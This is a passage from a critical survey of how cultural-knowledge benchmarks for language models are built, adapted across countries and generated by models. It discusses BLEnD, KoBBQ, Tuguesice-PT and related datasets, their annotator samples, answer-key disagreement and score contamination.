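For *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, the organisers extended the test to 17 more combinations of language and culture, from Irish to Sri Lankan Tamil. They mostly translated the existing English questions, and where the language was already covered they only changed the country, for example from the US to Australia. They needed almost no new questions, but they had to gather about 42,500 new answers from five local people per question, more than were collected for the original benchmark.

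Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The GaoYao Benchmark*, extended a selection of the questions to 18 more cultures, using only three people for each. Their reviewers then discarded about 41% of the raw data, some because it was duplicated, such as "Mum" and "Mother", and some because it was wrong. One annotator answered a German question about where mothers recover after giving birth with "Wochenbett", which is the period after birth, not a place.

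### Five people and one right answer

In each of the eight places where Myung and colleagues recruited people directly, the same five people answered all the questions. The five in West Java and the five in Azerbaijan were all under 30. The five from Assam, in north-eastern India, were all women. The five from Ethiopia were all men, four of them with master's degrees, so the benchmark's answers about what people in Ethiopia do on a weekend come only from these men.

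Even five people often disagree. These are the leading answers to some of the questions, with the number of people who gave each one:

| Question | Place | Answers and votes |
|---|---|---|
| What street food do people like to eat? | Mexico | tacos 5, quesadillas 3, tamales 2 |
| What street food do people like to eat? | UK | kebabs 2, burgers 2, fish and chips 2 |
| What is the most popular indoor sport? | Indonesia | badminton 4, futsal 2, table tennis 1 |
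| What is the most popular indoor sport? | South Korea | climbing 2, badminton 1, basketball 1 |
| What do families like to do with a child at weekends? | Greece | a stroll 1, cinema 1, playground 1 |

Across the benchmark, the most popular answer got an average of 3.16 votes out of 5, with averages ranging from 2.78 in Northern Nigeria to 3.50 in South Korea. If the answer key had contained only the most popular answer, the people who supplied the answers would have scored about 63%.

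This probably understates how much they agree. On average about one response in five was "I don't know" or something similar, so only about four people gave an answer, and just over three of them gave the same one. Somebody who writes "kebabs" may think fish and chips is an equally good answer. But five people are a tiny sample. If three out of five give an answer, the true share of the population who would give it could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the most common answer might well have been different with another five people. Many everyday questions have no single correct answer, and a test that accepts only one will reject sensible replies.

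The short-answer version avoids this because any local answer counts, even if only one person gave it. Myung and colleagues leave out questions that three or more of the five people couldn't answer.

Accepting every local answer is lenient, but it leaves out answers that no annotator mentioned. If one local person in five would give a certain answer, the chance that none of the five annotators gives it is 0.8⁵, or about a third. With three annotators, as in the extension by Liu and colleagues, it is about a half.

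The American key also has more answers per question than the Ethiopian key (an average of 4.4 against 2.6), so a model has more ways to be right about the US. But the number of answers can't explain most of the difference in scores, because the key for Assam is the longest (4.7 answers) and models did badly there.

### Turning other countries' answers into wrong options

The multiple-choice version does need a single correct answer for each question. Myung and colleagues use the answer with the most votes, and drop a question for a country if no answer there got more than one vote, as happened with a question about weekends in Greece. The wrong options are answers from other countries. Each must have at least two votes in its own country, and no two can come from the same country. If too few answers qualify, GPT-4 generates more.

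Disagreement does less harm here because no wrong option may resemble a local answer. A model asked about South Korean indoor sports only has to pick climbing over sports that people named in other countries, and never has to choose between climbing and badminton.

The weakness of using the same questions everywhere is that a model may be able to answer them by association. When asked on which holiday families reunite, South Korean respondents said Chuseok, Azerbaijani respondents said Novruz, and Assamese respondents said Bihu. A model given these three options for South Korea could pick Chuseok because it is a Korean word, without knowing what Koreans do on that day.

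Liu and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts. On the original multiple-choice questions, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 78.1%, while Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family about 30 times its size, scored 72.6%. After they wrote new wrong options and had a language model rephrase the items, the small model fell to 57.3% and the large one to 68.1%. They conclude that the rewriting removed shortcuts, but they had also told the rewriting model to make the items harder, partly by using idioms and figurative language. The small model may have struggled with the English. Its higher score before the rewriting is better evidence of shortcuts, because a small model shouldn't know more about 16 cultures than a much larger one from the same family.

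One question can also produce many items, because the team combines the wrong options in different ways. The 500 templates became 37,557 multiple-choice items. Of Iran's 3,699 items, 2,135 are about holidays and leisure, so a model's score for Iran depends mostly on that one topic. *CORAL* (2026), a study of systems that search for documents before answering, avoids this by using only one version of each question.

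### Scores in 2024 and 2026

The models that Myung and colleagues tested in 2024 answered an average of 79% of the short-answer questions correctly for the US, 51% for Iran in Persian and 12% for Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4 scored 83% for the US and 26% for Ethiopia, or 46% when asked about Ethiopia in English. These models are all old now, but you can see from the scores why the design attracted attention. A test translated from American questions and answers could not have revealed this gap.

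Later results on the same questions are hard to interpret because the answers have been public since 2024. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, one team's system, which combined GPT-5.2 with document search, scored 100% on short answers for China and 97.8% for Ethiopia in both Amharic and English. It scored at least 93% in all of the original 16 places, but averaged 59.5% on the newly collected answers.

Even a knowledgeable local person could hardly score 100% on questions that local people answer in different ways, so the system had probably seen the published answers. The organisers think it plausible that companies had trained GPT-5 and Gemini on them, and the answers could also have been among the documents that the system searched. High scores on the original 2024 questions, including the 99 for South Korea and 92 for North Korea mentioned earlier, are therefore weak evidence of progress.

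The new results are more trustworthy and show that researchers can safely reuse public questions if the local answers are new, because knowing what Americans answered doesn't help with Bulgaria. On the new short-answer questions, the best team and GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt both averaged 59.5%. GPT-4.1 scored 85% for Singapore in English but 31% for Morocco in Arabic. For Ireland, it scored 41% in Irish and 60% in English.

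The multiple-choice questions were much easier than the short-answer ones. The best team averaged 94.8% on the new multiple-choice questions and GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7%, which leaves little room to separate strong models. Part of the gap between the formats comes from how software marked the short answers. The winning multiple-choice team had people check its short answers in Persian, and they scored the system 18 points higher than the software did. The organisers did not accept answers that were merely similar in meaning, because "croissant" and "bread" are similar but people may eat only one of them for breakfast.

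### Generalisations, clichés and Thanksgiving in China

In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) object to the design itself. They point out that questions like "What do young people from Spain usually drink at the night club?" ask for a generalisation. People generalise differently about the same subject, so they won't agree on one answer. Branco and colleagues also think such questions invite the sort of clichés a tourist would notice.

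The votes show that they are right about the disagreement. The usual remedy is to accept several answers. Liu and colleagues asked the same nightclub question about Malaysia and accepted both "beer" and "carbonated drinks". Their answer key averages 2.17 answers per question.

The evidence on clichés is more mixed. People who reviewed a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers for Myung and colleagues judged 48% of those about Ethiopia to be stereotypes. For West Java, GPT-4 kept answering food questions with seblak, a famous local dish. It lost marks for these clichés because local people had given more ordinary answers. Five local people can still repeat clichés about their own country, but a model doesn't automatically earn marks for repeating outsiders' clichés.

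Some questions also don't fit the culture they are asked about. The Chinese version of BLEnD contains a question about the main dish at Thanksgiving, a holiday people in China don't celebrate. Branco and colleagues regard this as a distortion caused by moving questions between countries.

The "not applicable" reply is for questions that don't fit a particular culture. If anyone in any of the 16 places gave that reply, Myung and colleagues removed the question from the multiple-choice version for all of them. The organisers of the 2026 competition likewise allowed a Bulgarian to reply that a question about the Mid-Autumn Festival doesn't apply.

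Letting each culture supply its own answers removes the absurd questions, but it doesn't add any that fit better. The number of people who couldn't answer a question roughly indicates how well it suits a place. In South Korea, an average of 0.42 people out of five couldn't answer a question, compared with 1.91 in Northern Nigeria. For questions about holidays and leisure, the Northern Nigerian average was 2.48, or about half of the people asked. Northern Nigeria has many holidays, so the questions probably don't suit it well.

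### Should the question name the country?

Chatbot users don't normally begin their questions with "in Portugal". Branco and colleagues argue that naming the country gives the model a clue and hides which culture it would otherwise have assumed.

Tuguesice-PT tests this with 327 questions about Portugal, written in Portuguese. Nine undergraduates wrote the questions and a separate team checked them. Each question had to be factual, with one short answer that anyone who grew up in Portugal would know. It couldn't mention Portugal, and its answer had to be different in other Portuguese-speaking countries. Ideally, ChatGPT and similar chatbots would get it wrong. One example is "In what year did the republican revolution take place?"

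For comparison, they made BLEnD-PT by machine-translating 232 BLEnD questions into Portuguese and correcting the translations. The checking team supplied the answers. They ran seven models on both sets, first with the question alone and then with an added instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context. Gervásio is a version of Llama with extra training for European Portuguese, and Sabiá is a model for Brazilian Portuguese. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

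| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, told to assume Portugal | BLEnD-PT, question alone | BLEnD-PT, told to assume Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
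| Sabiá 7B | 8.0 | 27.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |

Branco and colleagues conclude that Tuguesice-PT is better than BLEnD-PT at distinguishing models specialised in a culture from those that aren't. Without the instruction, Gervásio 70B beat Llama 70B by 14 points on Tuguesice-PT and by less than 2 on BLEnD-PT. But the two smaller models were only 1.5 points apart on Tuguesice-PT, a difference of about five questions, so only the 70B pair supports the conclusion.

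In the columns with the instruction, which told the models that the questions were about Portugal, Llama 70B scored slightly higher than Gervásio 70B. The extra training therefore doesn't seem to have taught Gervásio more of these facts. The 14 points probably reflect a greater tendency to assume that a question in Portuguese is about Portugal. That tendency is worth measuring, especially for a model meant for Portuguese users, but it is different from knowing about Portugal.

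The instruction made little difference on BLEnD-PT, except for Sabiá, which gained 11 points. Branco and colleagues see this as a sign that BLEnD's design hides how poorly models fit a culture. A simpler explanation is that the questions already mentioned Portugal, so the instruction added no information. The lower scores on Tuguesice-PT don't show that it is a better test, since it was built by looking for questions that chatbots get wrong.

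Leaving out the country also means that a question can again have more than one right answer. Portugal became a republic in 1910 and Brazil in 1889. A model asked in Portuguese when the country became a republic could reasonably answer "1889", since far more people speak Portuguese in Brazil than in Portugal, but it gets no marks if the question was written about Portugal. Some questions contain a word that only one of the two countries uses, such as "autocarro", which means "bus" in Portugal (Brazilians say "ônibus"), but many don't.

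Requiring every question to have one factual answer avoids vague generalisations, but it also rules out most questions about breakfast, weekends and street food. Branco and colleagues' examples include the first king and the number of World Cups the national football team has won. These are closer to school history and sports trivia than to everyday life, even if every Portuguese person knows them.

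### One list of questions for everyone

The remaining objection is that using a single list means viewing every culture from the outside. Branco and colleagues raise it mainly against newer datasets that have different questions for each country but one fixed list of topics. They also find it suspicious that BLEnD has mostly the same questions for every culture.

BLEnD does use questions that people from all 16 places proposed, so the list doesn't reflect only one country's interests. Myung and colleagues also recorded the language each question came from, so researchers could check whether models do better on questions that English speakers proposed.

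Unlike separately written questions, the shared list also allows comparisons between cultures. Translated tests are attractive for the same reason, but they keep the American answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the answer keys differ in length and the annotators differ in age and education.

Researchers can also use the answers to compare cultures. Myung and colleagues counted how many words the answers from each pair of places had in common. Indonesia and West Java overlapped most, which makes sense because West Java is part of Indonesia. The US and UK also had a high overlap, as did Spain and Mexico. Northern Nigeria overlapped least with Greece, Ethiopia and South Korea.

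The second step of the design removes questions about things that exist in only one culture. Liu and colleagues give the example of Chunyun, the huge rush of travel around the Chinese Spring Festival. Chunyun could appear in BLEnD as an answer, perhaps to a question about when people travel most, but not as the subject of a question.

Liu and colleagues therefore score the two kinds of knowledge separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 23 models on questions about things that many cultures share and eighth on questions about things unique to one culture. DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked 16th on the first set and fourth on the second. The second set covers only Chinese and Spanish, and several of the models that ranked higher on it than on the first are Chinese. These models may have done well because they know a lot about China, and questions about things unique to Nigeria or Greece might produce a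 different ranking.

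## Can existing items be adapted to the target culture instead of rewritten?

In a shared-question design, the questions are the same for every country and only the answers can differ, so researchers would have to drop a question about Thanksgiving dinner for China. With adaptation, they could change it to one about the family dinner on the eve of Chinese New Year and get the answer from people in China.

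People who adapt a benchmark sort its items and then fill the gaps:

- They keep an item that fits the target culture as it stands, and only translate it.
- They modify an item that has a local equivalent, and change the answer where necessary.
- They remove an item if the target culture has nothing comparable.
- They add items about things that the source benchmark never asked about.

### Sorting stereotypes in South Korea and Spain

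Two well-documented uses of this procedure started from BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), an English test of whether models rely on American stereotypes. Each BBQ item is a short story about two people from different groups. In one, a man and a woman get hard maths questions at a job interview, and the model must say who is bad at maths. Half the stories don't include the answer, so the right reply is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the woman in that version of the maths story is relying on a stereotype. The other half include the answer. BBQ stores its stories as templates, with blanks for the people.

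Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed the sorting scheme in *KoBBQ*, their adaptation of BBQ to South Korea. They kept a story about a grandfather who struggles with a taxi app, changing only Walmart to the Korean chain E-Mart and Uber to KakaoTaxi. They removed a story about gun-owning neighbours. They modified templates when Koreans hold the same stereotype about a different group. For example, BBQ links drug use with poor people, but Koreans link it with rich people, so a literal translation of that item would treat the wrong answer as the stereotyped one.

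Four members of the team, all native Koreans, did the sorting. A survey company then asked 100 people, balanced by age and gender, about each stereotype. Jin and colleagues dropped a stereotype if more than half of the respondents said it didn't exist in Korea, or if the rest didn't agree clearly enough on which group it applied to. They also dropped stories that most readers misunderstood. These checks cut the templates from 334 to 268, removing about a fifth of those that native Koreans had chosen or written.

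Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues (2025), in *EsBBQ and CaBBQ*, used the same scheme to make Spanish and Catalan versions for Spain. The table shows how many templates each project put in each class. The Korean figures for kept, modified and new templates count only those that survived the survey.

| | KoBBQ (South Korea) | EsBBQ and CaBBQ (Spain) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 107 | 145 |
| Modified | 42 | 68 |
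| Removed | 48 | 21 |
| New | 119 | 110 |
| Total in the finished test | 268 | 323 |

The team in Spain first asked the public an open question about which negative stereotypes they had heard, observed or experienced. Volunteers sent in 705 answers, which contained 289 different stereotypes. The team then looked for each BBQ stereotype in these answers and in published sources, such as research, news articles, statistics, Wikipedia and blog posts by members of the affected groups.

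A translation graduate from Spain adapted the templates, and two other people revised them. A professional translator from Catalonia then checked the Spanish and wrote the Catalan version. For the new templates, at least four of 17 residents of Spain checked whether the questions matched the intended stereotype. The team discarded about 6% for lack of agreement.

How much needs changing depends heavily on the topic. One adaptation of BBQ kept 74 of the 79 templates on age, disability and gender, but only 15 of the 80 on nationality, race and religion.

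The number of kept templates may be too high, because the Spanish rule was easier to satisfy than the Korean one. A stereotype could stay if it appeared in the survey or in a published source, and people who search for evidence of a stereotype often find some. Nobody asked a balanced sample of people whether they recognised each stereotype, and most survey respondents came from majority groups. Of the 17 people who checked the new templates, 15 were under 30 and none came from Andalusia, although the templates include stereotypes about Andalusians. That is a smaller problem, because they were checking the wording and not whether the stereotypes exist.

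### What carries over to cultural knowledge

The same sorting works for a test of cultural knowledge, but the answers need more work. In BBQ, the correct reply is either in the story or "nobody can tell" in every country, and only the label marking which reply is stereotyped depends on the culture. In a cultural question-answering benchmark, the correct answers vary by culture, so each modified item needs a new answer from local people and wrong options that they would reject.

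Kept items are also less useful in a test of cultural knowledge than in a bias test like BBQ. A stereotype that exists in both countries is worth testing in both, but a knowledge question with the same answer in both can't show that a model assumes Spain is like the US. Of the 213 BBQ templates that survived adaptation to Spain, 68% were translated without other changes. Makers of a cultural benchmark with a similar share of kept items should report scores on those items separately.

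Jin and colleagues compared KoBBQ with a machine translation of BBQ, using only the kept and modified templates. When the story contained the answer, GPT-4 got 94.9% of the kept items right in KoBBQ and 86.2% in the machine translation. The gap mostly reflects KoBBQ's better wording and isn't evidence about cultural knowledge, because a model needs only to understand the story to answer. The models tested are also old now.

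On stories without an answer, the models were less accurate and showed more bias on the new templates than on the adapted ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that the new templates reveal biases that had gone unexamined. The new templates also cover different topics, such as regional origin and education, which may explain part of the difference.

### Finding the answers that differ

To adapt existing items, somebody has to notice which answers differ between cultures. Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues (2025, *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level*) built MIND, software that helps with this, and tried it on English and Spanish documents about the health of mothers and babies.

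MIND first groups passages in both languages by topic. A language model writes yes-or-no questions from the English passages and answers each one twice, once from the English passage and once from related Spanish passages. It then labels each pair of answers as agreeing, contradictory, different for cultural reasons, or lacking enough information to tell. People review the cases it flags.

When two passages differ, the right answer key depends on whether they contradict each other or describe different cultures. If one passage presents a contraceptive injection as safe for new mothers and another warns of blood clots, someone has to find out which advice is right and correct the error. But if one passage describes Afghan grandmothers delivering babies at home and another describes doctors in Burma scheduling Caesareans, both can be true, and the key needs a separate answer for each culture.

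Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues report that MIND reliably finds inconsistencies, including in documents on other subjects. But it needs a lot of text in both languages. They had about 542,000 English passages and 333,000 Spanish ones, and few languages have that much text on one subject. MIND's questions come only from the English passages, so it can't find topics that appear only in the Spanish ones.

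### Adapting one item

An invented item shows what has to change. The original is American, and the target culture is West Java.

| | Original | Only names and units changed | Fully adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Emily lives in Ohio and drives 10 miles to work. What does she probably have for breakfast? | Siti lives in West Java and rides 16 kilometres to work. What does she probably have for breakfast? |
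| Options | eggs, porridge, soy milk, pancakes | eggs, porridge, soy milk, pancakes | porridge, soy milk, pancakes, muesli |
| Answer key | eggs | eggs | porridge |

The middle column shows the usual mistake, an item that looks local but is worse than a literal translation. A Sundanese translation of the original would still be about Ohio, and "eggs" would still be right. Replacing Emily with Siti makes the question about West Java, where "eggs" is wrong.

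Some people in West Java may well eat eggs for breakfast, so "eggs" can't safely remain as a wrong option. Local people also have to confirm that the other three wrong options are wrong there.

This mistake is easy to miss because the question reads well. Kim and colleagues warn that reviewers tend to assume well-written text is correct. To correct the machine translations in GAIA-v2-LILT, they therefore had reviewers tick a separate box for each kind of problem, including a mismatch between question and answer.

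The Korean task about returning bottles on a road trip needed this kind of thorough adaptation. Replacing the American highways and recycling rewards can change the result of the calculation, so adapting the task also means checking the answer. An agent gains little by translating the adapted task back into English, because it still needs facts about Korea. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on this shortcut but don't measure how often agents take it. They also accept that a literal translation is realistic for some users, such as expatriates.

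All 165 tasks remain in every language, and those with no Korean equivalent keep their American setting. The adaptation was also meant to keep each task as hard as the original. One riddle, for example, is written backwards in English. The first Korean version put the sentence in normal order and left only the clue word reversed, in English, which made the riddle much easier. The reviewers then reversed the whole Korean sentence and used a Korean clue.

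Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34.6% of the machine-translated Korean tasks before they were corrected and 64.8% afterward, compared with 73.9% in English. Across three models and five languages, the corrections raised scores by 10.9 to 32.7 points. Most of the corrections weren't cultural, however. Awkward wording was the most common problem, and one German task had been translated into Italian with the answer included. The gains therefore show that the machine translations were poor, but not how much the cultural changes contributed.

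### Comparing a localised sentence with its original

*CULTIVAR* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares original items with localised versions, but it tests translation into English, not question answering. Its 200 original sentences come from FLORES, a widely used translation test whose sentences were originally written in English. Each contains at least two names, such as those of people, places or organisations.

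GPT-5.5 rewrote each sentence for a particular place in both the source language and English, keeping its structure as far as possible. One person who had lived in the place checked all 200 pairs, and on average accepted 70% unchanged and edited 28%. The benchmark covers 27 combinations of language and place, such as German for Switzerland and Chinese for Singapore.

Each localised sentence has much the same structure as its original, so a drop in score suggests that a model has trouble with the local content or has overfitted to the original test. The team scored translations from 32 models with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference translation.

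For most models, the average score changed by less than two points. The ranking stayed almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.98 between the two versions. But Aya Expanse 8B lost 8.9 points and Seed-X-PPO-7B lost 9.7. The team suspects that these two models had adapted too closely to FLORES, but found no direct evidence of memorisation, since the models seldom produced words from the original sentences that no longer belonged in the translation.

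The models also translated content about the US better than content about some of the places where people speak the language. Scores for Chinese sentences rose by 0.9 points for content about the US, but fell by 1.5 for content about China and 4.3 for content about Singapore. The team sees this as a sign that the models' training data is skewed towards the US.

Part of the gap may come from the need to write Chinese names in Latin letters, which the American sentences didn't require. A Chinese speaker counted the errors made by 10 models and found 277 on the sentences about China and 199 on those about the US. Mistakes in writing these names accounted for 54 of the 78 extra errors. The British sentences are better evidence of a preference for American content, because the models made 279 errors on them even though their names also come from English. But one person localised each set, so the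 British sentences may have been harder.

The same design could work for question answering. If a model answered "eggs" for both Emily and Siti, it would have ignored the change of place. However, the answers would be harder to produce than Cultivar's. When GPT-5.5 rewrites a sentence, it can also write the English translation, because the translation follows from the sentence, but nobody can work out what people eat in West Java from the question alone.

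### What test makers learned before language models

Psychologists and education researchers have adapted tests for other countries for decades. In *Adapting Achievement Tests into Multiple Languages for International Assessments*, Hambleton explains that they prefer the word "adaptation" to "translation" because a test can measure something different even when the words match. For instance, Western intelligence tests reward quick answers, but some cultures attach little importance to speed in judging intelligence. People from those cultures may score lower on a perfectly translated test because they take their time.

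The traditional check on wording is back-translation. One translator puts the test into the new language, and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. The researchers compare the back-translation with the original, revise the translation and repeat the process until the two match. Haavisto and Welsch (2024), in *Questionnaires for Everyone*, point out that this takes many translators. They describe two recent studies that used back-translation to adapt questionnaires into Finnish, but neither repeated the process as the method requires.

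Back-translation can catch some errors of meaning. It should have caught one in the French version of a well-known personality test, where "I prefer to be by myself" had become "I prefer to be myself", but the error survived for many years. Back-translation can't show whether the content suits the people who will take the test. Hambleton's example is a reading passage about snow and ice, which can go into another language and back unchanged and still mean little to readers in a hot country. Back-translation would also miss an answer key that is wrong for the target culture, since "What do people usually have for breakfast?" and "eggs" would both come back from Sundanese intact.

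Hambleton prefers to have two people translate the test independently and a third reconcile their versions. The reviewers then work on the text that people will read. Hambleton also wants translators to know both cultures, the subject and the principles of good test writing, and insists on trying the test out on people from the target group.

Many researchers skip this last step. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 300 studies, only a small fraction of which reported systematic pretesting. Even a short text can take a lot of work to translate. When the team translated a 10-statement English questionnaire into Chinese, four bilingual experts discussed it for about 75 minutes and still weren't sure how to express that a system "seemed emotionally intelligent". Four more people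 had to settle the wording.

They then gave 400 people either the English or the Chinese version and tested for measurement invariance, meaning that a scale works the same way for different groups. They checked whether the same statements belonged together in both languages, whether each was equally closely tied to the quality it was meant to measure, and whether people who perceived the same amount of empathy gave the same ratings on average. The Chinese version passed all three tests. In an earlier German version, the statement about trusting the system was less closely tied to the rest of the scale than it was in English.

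Test makers can also find questions that work differently for two groups by comparing people from each group who did equally well on the test as a whole. If one question is much harder for one of the groups, it probably depends on something other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Such a question is usually a defect in a psychological test, but in a translated cultural benchmark it may need a new answer key. For example, people in West Java would be marked wrong on the breakfast question because the answer key lists "eggs". The method assumes that most of the other questions are sound, so it would work badly if a large share of the keys were wrong.

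The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines. Three cover conditions to meet before the work begins, five cover developing the test, and four cover confirming that it works. The other six cover administration, scoring and interpretation, and documentation.

Hambleton's steps, based on the first edition, include deciding whether to adapt the test at all, a decision benchmark makers could easily skip. If nobody needs to compare the two groups, a new test may be easier to make and more relevant.

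### Who chose the questions

Adapted items still cover the topics that people in the source culture chose. An American benchmark adapted for West Java might include questions about breakfast, commuting and school because Americans thought of those topics. Even if local people correct every answer, they may never get to add a question about something that matters only to them.

Only new items can test stereotypes that the original benchmark lacks. KoBBQ has four categories that BBQ lacks: region of origin, family structure, political orientation and education. The open survey in Spain led to 35 templates about Spanish regions. According to Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues, another team adapted BBQ for the Basque Country without adding any templates or categories, so it can test only stereotypes already included for the US.

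New templates make up 34% of the Spanish test and 44% of the Korean one. These shares depend on how many templates the researchers wrote, so they don't measure how much BBQ had missed. The new templates also follow BBQ's format, with two people from different groups and a question about which one fits the stereotype. Each new item takes about as much work as a native one, so filling more gaps reduces the work saved by starting from an existing benchmark.

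## Can language models write the new questions and answers?

New items are the expensive part of a cultural benchmark, whether they fill gaps in an adapted test or make up a native one. A language model can write them for a fraction of a cent each. To test how good such items are, Putri and colleagues built Indonesian and Sundanese benchmarks in three ways and compared the results.

### The same kind of test, made three ways

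All the items follow the format of CommonsenseQA, with five options each.

- **Adaptation by a model.** The team asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether the topic of each English CommonsenseQA question fitted Indonesia or West Java ("Can snow be found in West Java?"), in five wordings, and took the majority answer. They picked about 2,000 items with an unsuitable topic, name or place. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote these for Indonesia, and Google Translate turned the Indonesian into Sundanese. After filtering, 1,855 items were left in each language.
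- **Writing by people.** Twelve native speakers, six per language, wrote about 1,500 questions in each language. They worked from 150 topics in each of five categories (food, places, culture, history and activities), which another person had drawn up. The five other annotators for that language then answered each question, and the team dropped it if more than three of them found it ambiguous.
- **Direct generation.** GPT-4 Turbo got the same topics and wrote the questions, options and answer key straight into each language. This produced 1,063 Indonesian and 1,183 Sundanese items.

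Putri and colleagues adapted the items from English to Indonesian and then to Sundanese because, in a trial of adapting directly from English to Sundanese, 90% of the items contained errors. For "bald eagle", GPT-4 Turbo invented a bird called "garuda puspa", which means something like "eagle flower".

They then checked 158 adapted items and 300 generated ones in each language by hand.

| Method | Language | Questions with no error | Sets of options with no error |
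|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from English | Indonesian | 75% | 63% |
| Adapted from English | Sundanese | 15% | 39% |
| Generated directly | Indonesian | 69% | 93% |
| Generated directly | Sundanese | 51% | 59% |

Any slip counted as an error, so the figures overstate how bad some of the items are. More than half of the faulty questions generated in Indonesian had only typos or similar slips. The problems in Sundanese were more serious. Nearly a third of the generated option sets were at least partly in the wrong language, and 8% were invalid, often because none of the five options was correct. The 15% for adapted Sundanese mostly reflects the quality of Google Translate in 2023, and a repeat today would probably give a much better figure.

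The drift towards "komodo" is more worrying because better translation wouldn't prevent it. GPT-4 Turbo sensibly replaced "snow" with "volcanic ashfall", but it turned "beaver" into "komodo", and the adapted topics overall lean heavily towards komodos. Putri and colleagues suggest that the model either knew too little about Indonesia or fell back on a standard choice when an English concept had no equivalent. A test adapted this way repeatedly covers something that foreigners already associate with the country.

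Direct generation avoids the komodo because people chose the topics. But GPT-4 Turbo often wrote a more general question than a person did on the same topic:

| Topic | GPT-4 Turbo's question | A person's question |
|---|---|---|
| Crackers | What are crackers usually made of? | What are *rambak* crackers made of? (animal skin) |
| Mountain | Where are mountains usually located? | What is the highest mountain in Indonesia? |
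| Era | Which era began with the end of the Cold War and the collapse of the Soviet Union? | How long did the New Order era last in Indonesia? |

The model's questions about mountains and the Cold War are in good Indonesian, but they have the same answer everywhere, so they don't test knowledge of Indonesia.

GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about which dance is traditional in Bali. The answer key lists Kecak as correct and Pendet as wrong, but Pendet is also Balinese, and it is the right answer to a human-written question about dance. People also wrote flawed questions, including an early one that asked which cake families serve at Eid, where every option was a cake they commonly serve. Reviewers sent such questions back to their writers, but nobody corrected the generated questions before they went into the test.

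Twelve models generally scored higher on items written by GPT-4 Turbo than on items written by humans, though the gap was smaller for stronger models. Putri and colleagues conclude that the generated questions are less challenging and advise against relying on them alone.

The multiple-choice options also hid gaps in the model's knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo got about 90% of the human-written Indonesian questions right with options, but only 75% of a sample of 100 without them. When asked in Indonesian which dishes people eat with chopsticks, it listed Japanese, Korean and Chinese food and left out Indonesian noodle dishes such as *mie ayam*. That answer is defensible for a question that names no country, but an answer key that a model wrote this way would reflect the wrong culture.

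### Newer generators

*Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) repeated the comparison with later models. Each item is a four-sentence story in Sundanese or Javanese with a right and a wrong final sentence. Two native speakers per language judged 50 stories from each source, and a story counted as correct or culturally relevant only if both agreed.

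| Who wrote the stories | Correct (Sundanese / Javanese) | Culturally relevant (Sundanese / Javanese) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% / 96% | 96% / 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86% / 92% | 92% / 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% / 54% | 70% / 44% |
| Google Translate from Indonesian, corrected by native speakers | 100% / 100% | 14% / 18% |
| Native speakers | 100% / 100% | 96% / 66% |

The two best models matched native speakers on cultural relevance, but about one in five of GPT-4o's Sundanese stories was faulty. That estimate is based on 50 stories, so the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The comparison slightly favors the human writers, because a colleague had already tested their stories and discarded 71 of the 600 Javanese ones.

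The corrected translations did very poorly on relevance, even though the correctors had replaced names, buildings and food with local ones. Some of the gap exists because the instructions gave the models and the human writers a list of cultural topics, such as weddings and farming, whereas the translated stories came from a general Indonesian collection.

All these generators are old now, and current models presumably write better Sundanese. But even one that writes perfect Sundanese needs a source for its answers.

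### One procedure, repeated in each language

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *mCSQA*, used a model to avoid translation altogether. They repeated the same procedure in English, Japanese, Chinese, German, Portuguese, Dutch, French and Russian:

1. They took three related concepts in the language from ConceptNet, a public database that links everyday concepts (a student, for example, is capable of forgetting to do homework).
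2. GPT-3.5 wrote a question to which only one of the three was the answer, and reworded it if it sounded unnatural.
3. GPT-3.5 added two more wrong options without seeing the question.
4. GPT-3.5 tried to answer the question. If it succeeded, the question went into an "easy" set. If it failed, two crowd workers checked the question, and it went into a "hard" set only if both accepted the answer.

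Producing questions this way cost $0.002 each, compared with $0.33 for the original CommonsenseQA. It also produced questions that translation could not have. One Japanese item asks which word for "I" an elderly person would use, and all five options translate into English as "me".

Using the same procedure doesn't make the tests equally hard. GPT-4 got 81% right in English and 48% in Russian, while people got 93% and 94% on samples of 100. ConceptNet had too few suitable links to include Spanish. Many of the questions, such as one about which animals live in the open sea, also have little to do with culture.

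Sakai and colleagues also trained a model on each language's questions and tested it on the others. For most pairs of languages, its performance fell by less than 10% on the easy questions and more than 20% on the hard ones. They conclude that the hard questions need language-specific knowledge. They may, but people also did worse on the hard questions, and some seem merely vague. One is about the purpose of hand gestures while driving, and the right answer is "giving signal to", not "warning".

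About three quarters of the test questions are in the easy set, so no person checked them.

### Why a model-written test is circular

A model that writes from memory can only write questions to which it has some answer. Suppose local people would consider 100 facts about culture B worth testing. A model gives the right answer for 60 of them, the source culture's answer for 15, and no answer for the other 25. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example.

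| | The model's own test (75 questions) | A local test (100 questions) |
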